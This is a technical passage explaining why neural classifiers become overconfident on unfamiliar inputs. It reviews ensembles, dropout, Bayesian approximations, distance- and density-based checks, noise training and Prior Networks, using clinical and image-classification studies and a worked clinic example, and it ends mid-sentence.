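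Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, mostly failed to detect patients from groups missing from their training data. For most groups the AUROC was close to 50%, the score that guessing would give. The ensembles were even more certain about planned admissions than about the patients they had trained on. Emergency admissions were the easiest group to detect.

This is less alarming than it looks, because the models also predicted deaths among planned admissions very well, although they had never trained on such patients. They were less accurate for emergency admissions. Meijerink and colleagues conclude that the ensembles tended to be less certain about groups for which they predicted poorly, and that this is probably what matters most.

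A second test more closely resembled the example of the patient at (10, 10). To imitate a faulty sensor or a typing error, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10 or by 1,000 for all test patients, and repeated this for 30 features. On average, the ensembles were more certain about the corrupted records than the correct ones. Meijerink and colleagues partly defend this behavior, because if risk rises with body temperature, a model may reasonably give a patient at 100 °C an extremely high risk. But no living patient has that temperature, so a doctor should check the thermometer before acting on the prediction.

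*Bayesian Modelling in Practice* (Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues, 2019) had reported much better results on the same database a year earlier. The researchers trained a Bayesian neural network, which represents its weights by probability distributions instead of single numbers, and measured its uncertainty by how much its predictions varied when they drew different weights. They excluded all 7,821 newborns in the database from the training data. Before testing the network on the newborns, they replaced the newborns' ages and weights with averages from the training data, so that these obvious differences could not raise the uncertainty. It was still about 230% higher than usual on average. For a group of African American patients excluded in the same way, it was 130% higher.

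However, a group's average uncertainty can be more than three times as high while many of its members still get low scores, and Meijerink and colleagues measured how individuals ranked. The variance used to measure uncertainty also depends on the predicted risk. If the average prediction is a 5% risk of death, the variance can't exceed 0.0475, but at 50% it can reach 0.25. Some of the increase for newborns may therefore come from a higher predicted risk rather than from their being unlike the training data.

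Later work supports the more pessimistic results. *Trust Issues* tested a wide range of uncertainty methods on health records and found that almost none convincingly detected unfamiliar groups, which it notes partly conflicts with earlier findings. These studies mostly used small networks. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) instead used transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict deaths in the same intensive-care database. The predictions were well calibrated and separated patients who died from those who survived with an AUROC of 87%, but neither ensembles nor Bayesian layers reliably recognized unfamiliar patients.

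### Treatments that a kind of patient never received

In the example, the clinic's records show which treatment worked for each patient. Real records usually show only the treatment a patient received and what happened afterwards, so they also lack the outcomes of the treatments the patient didn't receive.

Suppose the clinic's doctors have always given treatment A to patients in cluster A. A check for unfamiliar patients would not flag someone at the centre of that cluster, because the clinic has treated many similar patients. But none of them received B, so a model that predicts this patient's outcome under B has to extrapolate from the patients who did receive it, about 7 units away.

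Statisticians call the missing condition overlap. With a single treatment that patients either receive (t = 1) or don't (t = 0), the probability that a patient with measurements x receives it is the propensity score, p(t = 1|x). Overlap holds if there is some number η, greater than 0 and less than one half, such that for every patient

η < p(t = 1|x) < 1 − η

Overlap often fails in practice, because doctors choose treatments for good reasons and some kinds of patient never get a particular drug.

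Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, show that a lack of overlap is the same problem as an unfamiliar input. By Bayes' rule, the density of patients like x among those who received the treatment is

p(x|t = 1) = p(t = 1|x) p(x) / p(t = 1)

If p(t = 1|x) is almost zero, the density of x among treated patients is almost zero too, even if patients like x are common. The model that predicts outcomes under treatment was then trained on almost no inputs like x.

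A common response is to discard patients whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1. Jesson and colleagues built an example in which this goes wrong, using pictures of handwritten digits as the patients. Half of the patients were nines, and one in nine of those received the treatment. All twos received it, as did half of each other digit. The data contain no untreated twos, so a model should not recommend anything for twos. The effect on nines is the best documented because there are so many of them. Even treated nines are twice as common as treated examples of any other digit except two. But nines have a low propensity score, so a typical cutoff discards some of them along with the twos.

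The researchers instead withheld recommendations when different versions of the same network disagreed about the treatment's effect, which led to fewer wrong recommendations. They also used a partly simulated benchmark on infant health and removed all children of unmarried mothers from its training data. Each method then withheld half of its recommendations. For one type of network, the error in the estimated effect was 1.3 when it withheld the most uncertain half and 2.3 when it used propensity scores to decide which half to withhold, which was no better than choosing at random.

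Jesson and colleagues measured whether the remaining recommendations were more accurate, so their result need not conflict with the intensive-care results, where disagreement between networks rarely revealed the missing groups. The intensive-care ensembles also tended to be less certain where they predicted poorly. Disagreement can thus help avoid errors even if it is a poor sign of unfamiliarity.

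### Language models as clinical classifiers

Most of the results so far come from networks trained only on data for their own task or pretrained on photographs. Hospitals can now give a language model a written case description and ask it to choose from a list of diagnoses. Such a model is trained on so much text that very few symptoms are new to it.

The list of diagnoses can still be incomplete. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on closed lists of diagnoses. One test used descriptions of migraine, stomach trouble and other complaints that matched none of the six diagnoses on the list. The maximum entropy for six options is 2.58 bits. The softmax outputs of four of the models had an average entropy between 1.0 and 2.1 bits, equivalent to an even split among two to about four diagnoses.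 These models were less certain than the clinic's classifier at (10, 10), but still too certain, given that none of the listed diagnoses fit. Entropy was even lower, at 0.7 to 1.2 bits, when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence in words.

On published case reports with seven possible diagnoses, the softmax outputs separated correct answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 76%. One of the models, AlpaCare-7B, was almost certain of its answers but was right in only 5.4% of cases, compared with about 14% for guessing. Case reports are a familiar kind of text for a language model, so softmax confidence can be badly wrong even on familiar input. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of the much larger models available in late 2026.

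Sharma and colleagues got better results by having the model write descriptions of each diagnosis and comparing these with the patient's case. This raised the AUROC for finding errors to 92%, and the entropy for complaints outside the list came close to its maximum. High entropy alone still doesn't separate such complaints from ambiguous ones.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, studied a problem closer to the clinic's. They tested whether language models could predict, from doctors' notes, which drugs doctors in Uganda would prescribe to children with epilepsy. Neurologists who reviewed the models' reasoning found that the errors came largely from Western prescribing habits, which don't account for local practice. The models had learned about the drugs and the disease, but their assumptions came from a different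 population of patients and doctors.

The researchers then had a language model learn written guidance from the records of 50 patients at one hospital, and tested it there and at a second Ugandan hospital. For first visits at which the doctor prescribed a single drug, the doctor's choice was among the model's three suggestions 90% of the time at the first hospital and 87% at the second. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, was trained only on features from the first hospital's records, and it fell from 70% to 42%. The language model's broad earlier training seems to have made the change of hospital much less of a problem.

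The researchers also estimated the model's confidence by combining its predictions under five versions of the learned guidance. At the second hospital, the top suggestion matched the doctor's prescription in 75% of all cases, 95% of the most confident half and 99% of the most confident quarter. Confidence was therefore useful for choosing which cases a specialist should review, even at a hospital that had contributed no training data.

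Both hospitals are specialist centres for children in the same country, so the change between them was modest compared with the jump to the patient at (10, 10). Agreement with the doctor doesn't prove the prescription was the best, since doctors can only prescribe what is available and affordable. Rajesh and colleagues warn that the model could still be overconfident when the patients change. They chose the confidence thresholds after seeing the test results, whereas a clinic would have to set them in advance and keep checking them.

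## Does averaging several models solve the problem?

The useful confidence scores in the Ugandan study came from combining predictions under five versions of the same guidance. Many researchers hope averaging will also identify unfamiliar inputs. Since the clinic's records don't determine the answer at (10, 10), different networks may answer differently there. If the networks agree near the records but disagree far from them, their average will be confident about ordinary patients and unsure about very unusual ones.

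### Three ways to average

The simplest method is a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several copies of a network, five by default, and averages their probabilities. Each copy trains on the whole training set, but starts from different random weights and goes through the examples in a different order. If two copies are certain of treatment A, two of C and one of B, the ensemble gives A 40%, C 40% and B 20%.

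Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on during prediction, run the same input through the network many times and average the results. They illustrate the intended effect with a sketch of a point far from the data. A single function puts the point in one class with probability 1, but averaging over a range of plausible functions gives a less extreme probability.

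Bayesian averaging combines the predictions from every possible setting of the model's parameters, weighting each setting by how plausible it is given the training data. This is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it, and many regard ensembles and dropout as rough approximations.

Averaging several models doesn't guarantee that they will disagree about inputs far from the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that neither ensembles nor dropout explicitly compares an input with the training inputs. These methods detect an unfamiliar input only if the models happen to respond to it differently.

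### Five classifiers for the clinic

Different starting weights make no difference to the clinic's linear classifier, because training it is a convex problem and gradient descent approaches the same boundaries from any start. For such cases Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the records, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct records.

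Suppose five members place the boundary between A and C at 27, 29, 30, 31 and 34 degrees, and otherwise resemble the ideal classifier. The patient at (10, 10) lies at 45 degrees, so all five recommend A. The least confident member, with its boundary at 34 degrees, gives the other treatments a combined probability of 8 parts in a billion. The ensemble gives them about 1.5 parts in a billion. That is more than a hundred times the probability the ideal classifier gives them, but still far too little to make a doctor hesitate. Mutual information, which is high when confident members disagree, is also practically zero.

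The members recommend different treatments only between 27 and 34 degrees. The patient at (10, 5.77) falls in this wedge, so the ensemble is unsure about that patient, as the single classifier was. If the other two boundaries vary as much, the three wedges cover 21 degrees, or about 6% of all directions. Each wedge widens from 1.7 units at the distance of the patient at (10, 10) to 12 units at a distance of 100, but its share of directions stays the same, so a patient who moves straight outwards along the 45-degree line never enters one.

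Dropout fails differently. The clinic's classifier has no hidden units, so dropout can only remove the measurements themselves. Suppose it sets each one to zero with a probability of 10%. At (10, 10), the classifier switches to treatment C when dropout removes the second measurement and stays with A when it removes the first. Averaged over many passes, the probability of A is 90%. This is only slightly lower than the 93% for a patient at the centre of cluster A and the 91% for one a unit to the right. A patient at (100, 100) also gets 90%. The variation between passes mostly reflects how much the recommendation depends on the second measurement, which has little to do with whether the clinic has seen similar patients.

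### When the members disagree more

Neural networks can learn boundaries that aren't straight. Google PAIR's 2023 interactive article *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* argues that training generally doesn't constrain a model's predictions away from the data, so different models make overconfident but different predictions there. In its two-dimensional example, an ensemble of models with linear boundaries gives uncertain predictions in a band that widens with distance from the data. Models with piecewise linear boundaries disagree more.

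If each of five members independently assigned 100% probability to a random one of the three treatments far from the data, all five would agree in only 1 of 81 cases. The ensemble's confidence would be 60% or lower in 86% of cases. Real members are not independent, however, because they share their architecture, their training method and most or all of their data.

Models trained on the same two-dimensional data often extrapolate alike, so their average can still be confidently wrong far from that data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) reports that the members of an ensemble trained on the same kind of half-moon data that Ulmer and Cinà used divided the plane in nearly the same way, along one diagonal line. The paper attributes this to the simplicity and low dimension of the data, and notes that ensembles have done well on many large datasets.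 *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (2021) reports the same failure with eleven small ReLU networks. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards differences between members made uncertainty increase with distance from the data. The developer chooses the weight of that term and so influences how quickly uncertainty grows.

Young proves for simplified models that how much the ensemble members disagree depends on the training procedure. If training always produces the same predictor, the members agree even when real uncertainty remains. If training leaves several solutions open, the variance between members is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale would quadruple the apparent uncertainty about a patient, even if the patient and the records stayed the same.

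### A ceiling on confidence

Bayesian averaging removes one defect of ReLU classifiers. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove that, for two classes, it keeps confidence below a limit no matter how far the input is from the training data.

The clinic example illustrates the argument if we leave out treatment B and use the milder classifier, whose logits are a quarter as large. Along the 45-degree line, A's logit exceeds C's by 0.448 per unit of distance. Suppose the clinic is unsure about this slope and describes it by a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. At distance d, the difference between the logits then has mean md and standard deviation sd, both proportional to distance.

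For a known lead z, the probability of A is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, which is the two-class form of softmax. Averaging it over the Gaussian has no exact formula, but a standard approximation is

p(A) ≈ σ( md / √(1 + (π/8)s²d²) )

If s is zero, this is σ(md), which tends to 1. If s is positive, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible at large distances. The numerator and denominator are then both proportional to d, which cancels:

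p(A) → σ( m / (s√(π/8)) )

The table shows the probability of A for m = 0.448:

| Distance from the origin | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 87% | 79% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 94% | 82% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 97% | 83% |
| Limit | 100% | 97% | 83% |

The ceiling is the share of plausible slopes that are positive, because very far out any positive slope gives near-certainty in A and any negative slope gives near-certainty in C. That share is 98.7% for s = 0.2 and 84% for s = 0.448, and the approximation gives almost the same figures. As with the ensemble, the average is uncertain about remote patients only if some plausible versions of the classifier recommend C.

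A ceiling below 100% can still be high. It would fall to 60% only if s were about four times m. The ceiling rises as the clinic collects more ordinary records, even if none of the new patients are anywhere near (10, 10). If the records largely determine the slope, four times as many would roughly halve s. With s = 0.1, the ceiling is 99.9%.

### Being a bit Bayesian

Kristiadi and colleagues obtain the Gaussian distribution from a Laplace approximation, which can be added to a network after training. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where the loss rises slowly and narrow where it rises steeply. With two classes, the formula above only divides the logit by a positive number, so the recommendation never changes. They also prove that confidence has a ceiling if only the last layer's weights get a distribution, which takes much less computation.

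The ceiling on confidence far from the data depends partly on the prior, which is the assumption, made before seeing the data, about how large the weights are likely to be. A wider prior lowers confidence far away, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues note that tuning the prior on familiar data alone is inadequate, because those data contain no information about remote inputs. They also tuned it on images of random noise, favoring settings that left the network unsure about those images.

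The test used the two classes of small colour photographs that were hardest for a network to tell apart, with random noise images scaled up 100 times as the unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary network had an average confidence of 96% on photographs and 99% on noise. The Laplace approximation lowered confidence on noise to 51%, but also lowered it on photographs to 76%. The AUROC for detecting noise rose from 11% to 99.5%.

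With more than two classes the evidence is experimental, and the last-layer method, which takes less computation, is less reliable. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, it was 17% confident after training on ten classes of photographs, but 99.9% confident after training on handwritten digits. An approximation that covered all layers lowered the confidence after training on digits to 56%. The gains were smaller on realistic unfamiliar images. For example, for a network trained on the photographs, the last-layer method raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers from 95.8% to 96.4%.

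In the follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the high ceiling to the variance of the logit, which grows only with the square of distance. They add a term whose variance is negligible near the origin, where they assume the data lie, and grows with the cube of distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and confidence falls towards an even split. This works because the added term grows with distance regardless of what the network has learned.

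### Exact averaging and the choice of prior

Poor approximations could explain the remaining failures, so several researchers tested methods that come closer to exact Bayesian inference. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) used a problem very like the clinic's, with two tight round clusters centred on (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Their methods included Monte Carlo dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of weights from the Bayesian distribution but is too slow for large datasets. Both were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes.

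Liu and colleagues then trained networks on handwritten zeros and ones and tested them on blends of the two. All the methods gave uncertain predictions for an even mixture. When the researchers extended the line of blends past a real zero or one, producing images unlike either digit, the Bayesian networks and dropout made confident predictions again. But dropout detected the unseen digits 2 to 9 as unfamiliar, so whether it fails depends on how the inputs differ from the training data.

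*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) studies infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian inference can be exact. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect the process that generated the data, and results from finite networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were consistent with this.

The result of exact averaging still depends on which functions are plausible under the prior. The average is uncertain at (10, 10) only if those functions include something like a wider cluster B. But if the true boundaries are straight, the clinic would need more records to learn them under such a broad prior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) argues that there is a general trade-off between good generalization and high uncertainty on unfamiliar data.

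### Six algorithms on synthetic data

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025, revised February 2026) compares averaging with other approaches on data whose true class probabilities are known. Each of its two main datasets has two classes and two measurements per input. Both classes surround the origin, and only distance from the origin helps tell them apart. They overlap so much that even the best possible classifier is right only about 74% of the time.

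The researchers trained six algorithms on 250 to 10,000 records, most of them within about 30 units of the origin, and then tested them at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. They measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the class probability:

| Algorithm | Where its uncertainty comes from | Typical result far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Spread across 20 networks | Probability near 1, spread near 0 |
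| Ensemble with conflictual loss | The same, with equal numbers of members biased towards each class | Probability near 1, spread near 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread across 200 passes | Probability near 1, spread near 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | A Dirichlet distribution from one network | Probability near 1 or a noisy 0.9, spread usually near 0 |
| Gaussian process | Similarity to the training records | Probability near one half, large spread |
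| Dirichlet process mixture | A model of inputs and classes together | Large spread, probability drifting from one half towards 1 with more records |

All six algorithms were reasonably well calibrated where data were plentiful. As the training set grew, average uncertainty on familiar data fell or stayed constant for all of them except evidential deep learning, where it rose. But none of the deep-learning methods consistently became more uncertain far from the data.

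Different settings did not change this. Varying the ensemble from 5 to 50 members made no significant difference, and neither did varying dropout from 50 to 500 passes. Some network sizes and learning rates produced more uncertainty far from the training data, but mostly in networks that also performed worse on ordinary data. With tanh units instead of ReLU, the probabilities levelled off at about 0.8 and the spread sometimes increased, though not reliably across datasets and directions.

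In the sparse outer part of the data, the networks' confident predictions almost exactly matched the true class probabilities in one dataset but not in the other. The spread of their predictions was flat or falling there in both datasets, so it did not show which extrapolation was wrong.

A third dataset had two statistically identical classes, so the correct probability was one half everywhere. Far from the data, the predictions of both kinds of ensemble and of dropout varied greatly with the settings and the direction. Evidential deep learning could produce the correct one half there, but with a spread close to zero, which suggests strong evidence for an even split even though there was none.

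The study's authors warn against generalizing beyond their synthetic datasets, and suggest that the methods might work better on bounded inputs.

### Photographs and larger models

Ensembles mostly failed on the intensive-care records, but they do help on photographs. In *probly*'s ImageNet comparison, published in November 2026, a deep ensemble was clearly better than a single network at detecting images very different from the training data, such as pictures of textures.

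The benefit may not carry over to every architecture. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process data with links between items. It found that independently trained networks converged to very similar functions and continued to agree when the inputs shifted and the networks' errors grew.

Larger models could make this worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) studies ensembles whose members are themselves averages of many models. The members disagree less as each one averages more models, and in the limit their disagreement vanishes. Disagreement among random forests, which average many decision trees, shrank as the number of trees per forest grew. If a large network acts internally like an average of many smaller ones, five large networks could disagree less than five small ones, even about an input that none of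 them has any basis for classifying.

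## Can a classifier learn to recognise that an input is unfamiliar?

An ensemble gives an uncertain prediction for the patient at (10, 10) only if its members happen to disagree there. A more direct method is to measure how far the patient lies from the clinic's records. The clinic can also add invented or borrowed examples of unfamiliar patients to its training data and train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions for them.

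### Distance from the clusters

The clinic's records are enough for a distance check. The clinic fits a Gaussian to each cluster and computes a new patient's squared distance from the nearest centre, in units of that cluster's standard deviation. With two measurements per patient, a fraction e^(−t/2) of a cluster's patients have a squared distance above t, so a limit of 13.8 includes 99.9% of them.

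The patient at (10, 10) scores 10² + 6² = 136 and a patient at the origin scores 16, so both go to a doctor. The patient midway between clusters A and C scores 12 and passes, but softmax splits the probability evenly between A and C for that patient, so an ordinary confidence threshold would catch it. If a cluster is stretched or tilted, the usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the distance in each direction by the cluster's spread in that direction.

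The check is less sensitive than the recommendation to the assumed spread of a cluster. Doubling the standard deviation of cluster B switched the classifier from near-certainty in treatment A to near-certainty in treatment B. The same change lowers the patient's squared distance from cluster B from 325 to 81, still about six times the limit. The clinic doesn't have to know the exact shape of a cluster's tails to see that this patient is far outside all three clusters. But the check only leads to a referral, and the doctor still has to choose a treatment.

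### Networks that respond only near the data

A classifier can also have this caution built in. The radial basis function (RBF) network that Hein and colleagues analyse stores the training points x_l and computes the logit of class k as

z_k(x) = Σ α_kl · e^(−γ|x − x_l|²)

where the sum runs over the stored points. Every term shrinks towards zero as x moves away from them, so all the logits approach zero and the probabilities become equal. For K classes, each probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest stored point reaches

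(1/γ) · ln( α / ln(1 + Kε) )

Here α is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. If the nearest stored point is at distance r, no two logits can differ by more than α·e^(−γr²), so far from the stored points the logits, and therefore the probabilities, are nearly equal.

Suppose the clinic stores only the three cluster centres, gives each a weight of 10 for its own treatment and zero for the others, and sets γ to one half. Confidence at the centre of cluster A is 99.99%. With α = 20, the theorem guarantees that each treatment gets a probability between 32% and 35% for anyone more than 3.6 units from every centre. At (10, 10) the three probabilities agree to about 28 decimal places. Doubling the weights would increase the guaranteed distance only to 3.8 units.

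This caution makes the network underconfident nearer the data. Two units from the centre of cluster A, where A is right for almost everybody, its confidence is about 66%, and one ordinary patient in seven is at least that far from a centre. Setting γ to one eighth raises the confidence there to more than 99%, but the guarantee then doesn't start until 7.2 units out. The clinic has to choose γ, and its records near the centres give little guidance on how far out confidence should start to fall. Hein and colleagues call finding a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

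### Distances inside a network

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, since two pictures of the same cat can differ in almost every pixel. Researchers therefore often measure distances between the features a trained network computes. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian for each class to the features in the last hidden layer and uses the resulting density as a measure of familiarity. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with the distance from the training examples. Both methods also constrain the network's layers, which should keep distant inputs from having nearly the same features.

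That constraint is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs get nearly the same features as familiar ones. Suppose, as before, that the network in the clinic example first rescales every patient's measurements to a length of 4, which keeps only the patient's direction from the origin. The patient at (10, 10) is 45 degrees from the middle of cluster A, and about one ordinary A patient in 200 is at least that far off. A check on these features, with its limit set to reject one ordinary patient in a thousand, would let this patient through, although the same check on the original measurements gave a score ten times the limit.

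Rashid and colleagues tested DDU on unfamiliar noise and realistic images. It detected all the noise images that they had scaled up 10,000 times, while an ordinary network's confidence missed almost all of them. The results on realistic images were mixed. For a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, DDU missed 38% of the unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones, compared with 51% for softmax confidence. For a network trained on handwritten digits, DDU missed 48% and softmax confidence missed 11%.

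Li and colleagues tested whether feature distances fail because the features themselves overlap or because the distance uses them poorly. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to tell the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. A real detector cannot train on the unfamiliar images it will later encounter, so this classifier's performance is roughly the best that any score based on those features could achieve. On the harder datasets even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly, because some of their features coincided. The classifier of cats, airplanes and trucks that could hardly detect dogs is a small example of this overlap.

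The other reason is that most features don't help distinguish the unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and they add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given set of unfamiliar images, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which kind of unfamiliar images will appear.

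If the clinic records 998 further measurements that have nothing to do with this patient's peculiarity, each with a standard deviation of 1, the limit that takes in 99.9% of a cluster rises from 13.8 to 1,144. The other measurements add about 998 to the 136 that the patient at (10, 10) already scores. The average total is 1,134, which is below the new limit, so the patient would pass more often than not. The intensive-care records in which ensembles failed to detect missing groups had 714 features per stay.

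Larger networks learn more features and so detect more unfamiliar inputs, but detection improves slowly with size. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, the linear classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation on the hardest dataset. The best of six practical detectors did worse than the linear classifier at every size Li and colleagues tried. Adding softmax confidence to the feature distance did not consistently help.

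### When unfamiliar images look more likely

In principle, a model of the input density p(x) avoids feature collapse because it has to account for the whole input, not only what separates the classes. Deep generative models can learn such a density for images, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that these models can assign unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Li and colleagues cite two other papers from the same year with the same finding. This finding was one reason Hein and colleagues trained on noise instead.

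When there are many measurements, an input can have a high density and still be unfamiliar. Suppose each patient has 100 independent measurements with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical patient has a squared distance from the mean of about 100, and only one in a thousand is below 62. Somebody who is exactly average on all 100 measurements would be extremely unusual, yet would have the highest possible density, about 5×10^21 times that of a typical patient. A check that flags only low densities would rate this person as the most familiar. Li and colleagues agree that typicality matters more than density, but point out that typicality has several definitions, which can give different answers for the same input, and that choosing among them can be arbitrary.

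Density also depends on the scale of measurement, so changing the scale can change how patients rank. Suppose glucose readings of 5 and 10 are equally dense among the clinic's patients. Converting the same readings to a logarithmic scale multiplies the density at each one by the reading itself, so 10 becomes twice as dense as 5.

Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs the probability that an input comes from a different source, which is proportional to

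p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x)

A change of scale affects the numerator and denominator equally, so their ratio doesn't change. But the numerator requires some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like. In a one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A terrible model, centred far below all the data, flags high values and reaches 92.1%, but only because the unfamiliar values happen to be higher than the familiar ones.

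They saw the same conflict in real features. As they simplified the covariances of a Gaussian model of ImageNet features, the model fit familiar images worse but got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, failed badly at detecting unfamiliar images when they scored them by its training loss.

These problems matter when the two densities are of similar size. At (10, 10) the input density is so low that almost any guess about the numerator gives the same answer. The odds were 10^20 to 1 when outsiders were assumed to be scattered over a wide square. A density or distance check on the two original measurements would therefore refer this patient, and an RBF network would give each treatment a probability of one third. A check on a network's features would refer the patient only if the network had preserved the patient's distance from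 the clusters.

### Training on noise

If training never asks whether an input is familiar, the obvious remedy is to make it ask. Hein and colleagues add noise images to every batch of training data, half of them made by shuffling the pixels of real images and half by drawing pixels at random, with some smoothing afterwards. The loss becomes

average cross-entropy on real images + λ · average of ln(largest probability) on noise

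Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds a second term to the training loss for noise images, which is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) instead searches near each noise image, changing every pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, for the image on which the network is most confident. It then trains the network to be less confident on that image.

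The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on ten classes of small colour photographs. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs from the ten classes | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from 100 other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
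| ImageNet photographs, without similar classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Familiar photographs altered to fool the network | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

Neither method raised the error rate, which was 8.9% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.4% with ACET. CEDA fixed the overconfidence on the noise used in training but not on slightly altered noise. Both methods left the network's confidence on other photographs unchanged. For a network trained on handwritten digits, ACET cut average confidence from 65% to 24% on pictures of clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on handwritten letters.

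The theorem about ReLU networks still applies to networks trained in this way. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until the networks classified them with 99.9% confidence. For the network in the table, ACET raised the median scaling factor needed from 8 to 45. For a network trained on 100 classes, it stayed at 9.9.

The clinic can do something similar by inventing patients. Suppose it scatters as many invented patients as it has real ones evenly over a square from −12 to 12 on both measurements, and trains the classifier to give the three classes equal probabilities for them. A sufficiently flexible classifier would then learn a weighted average of the class posterior and one third. Its confidence would be 98% at the centre of cluster A, 67% at 2.6 units from the centre, and one third at (10, 10). About one in 30 ordinary patients lies more than 2.6 units out and would get less than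 67%. This training doesn't constrain the classifier's answers outside the square, such as at (20, 20), and a ReLU network would become certain again far enough out.

### Prior Networks

Equal probabilities don't distinguish an unfamiliar patient from one for whom several treatments are equally good. The Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales, with their Dirichlet outputs, are meant to keep these cases apart. Their training uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are the same:

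loss = E_in[ KL( Dir(α̂) ‖ p(μ|x, θ) ) ] + E_out[ KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ p(μ|x, θ) ) ]

The first average runs over familiar inputs and the second over stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. The target α̃ for a stand-in is the flat distribution, with every parameter equal to 1. The target α̂ for a familiar input has a large sum and favours the correct class. Malinin and Gales used a sum of 100 for photographs. With that sum and a probability of 1% for each wrong treatment, the target for a clinic patient who responded to A would be (98, 1, 1). Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, this loss sets the sum of the parameters.

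They trained on the same ten classes of photographs and used photographs from 100 other classes as stand-ins. The AUROC for detecting images from further sources, measured in every case by the largest class probability, was:

| Unfamiliar images | Standard network | Monte Carlo dropout | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 90.1% | 89.6% | 98.1% |
| Scenes | 89.8% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
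| Small ImageNet photographs | 87.5% | 87.6% | 94.3% |

The Prior Network's error rate was 8.5%, compared with 8.0% for the standard network. Since the table uses the same score throughout, the gain comes from the training and not from the Dirichlet distribution. Differential entropy, which requires that distribution, raised the result for house numbers only from 98.1% to 98.5%. Malinin and Gales attribute this small increase to the ten classes hardly overlapping, which leaves few ambiguous photographs to confuse with unfamiliar ones. The standard network never saw the stand-ins, so the comparison shows the value of the extra data as much as that of the method.

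The loss has a flaw where classes do overlap. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trace it to the order of the two distributions inside the KL divergence. For patients midway between clusters A and C, half of the records have the target (98, 1, 1) and half have (1, 1, 98). In the original order, a single Dirichlet distribution has to spread itself over both targets. In a later version by Malinin and Gales, which reverses the order, it settles on their average. For the midpoint these work out as follows:

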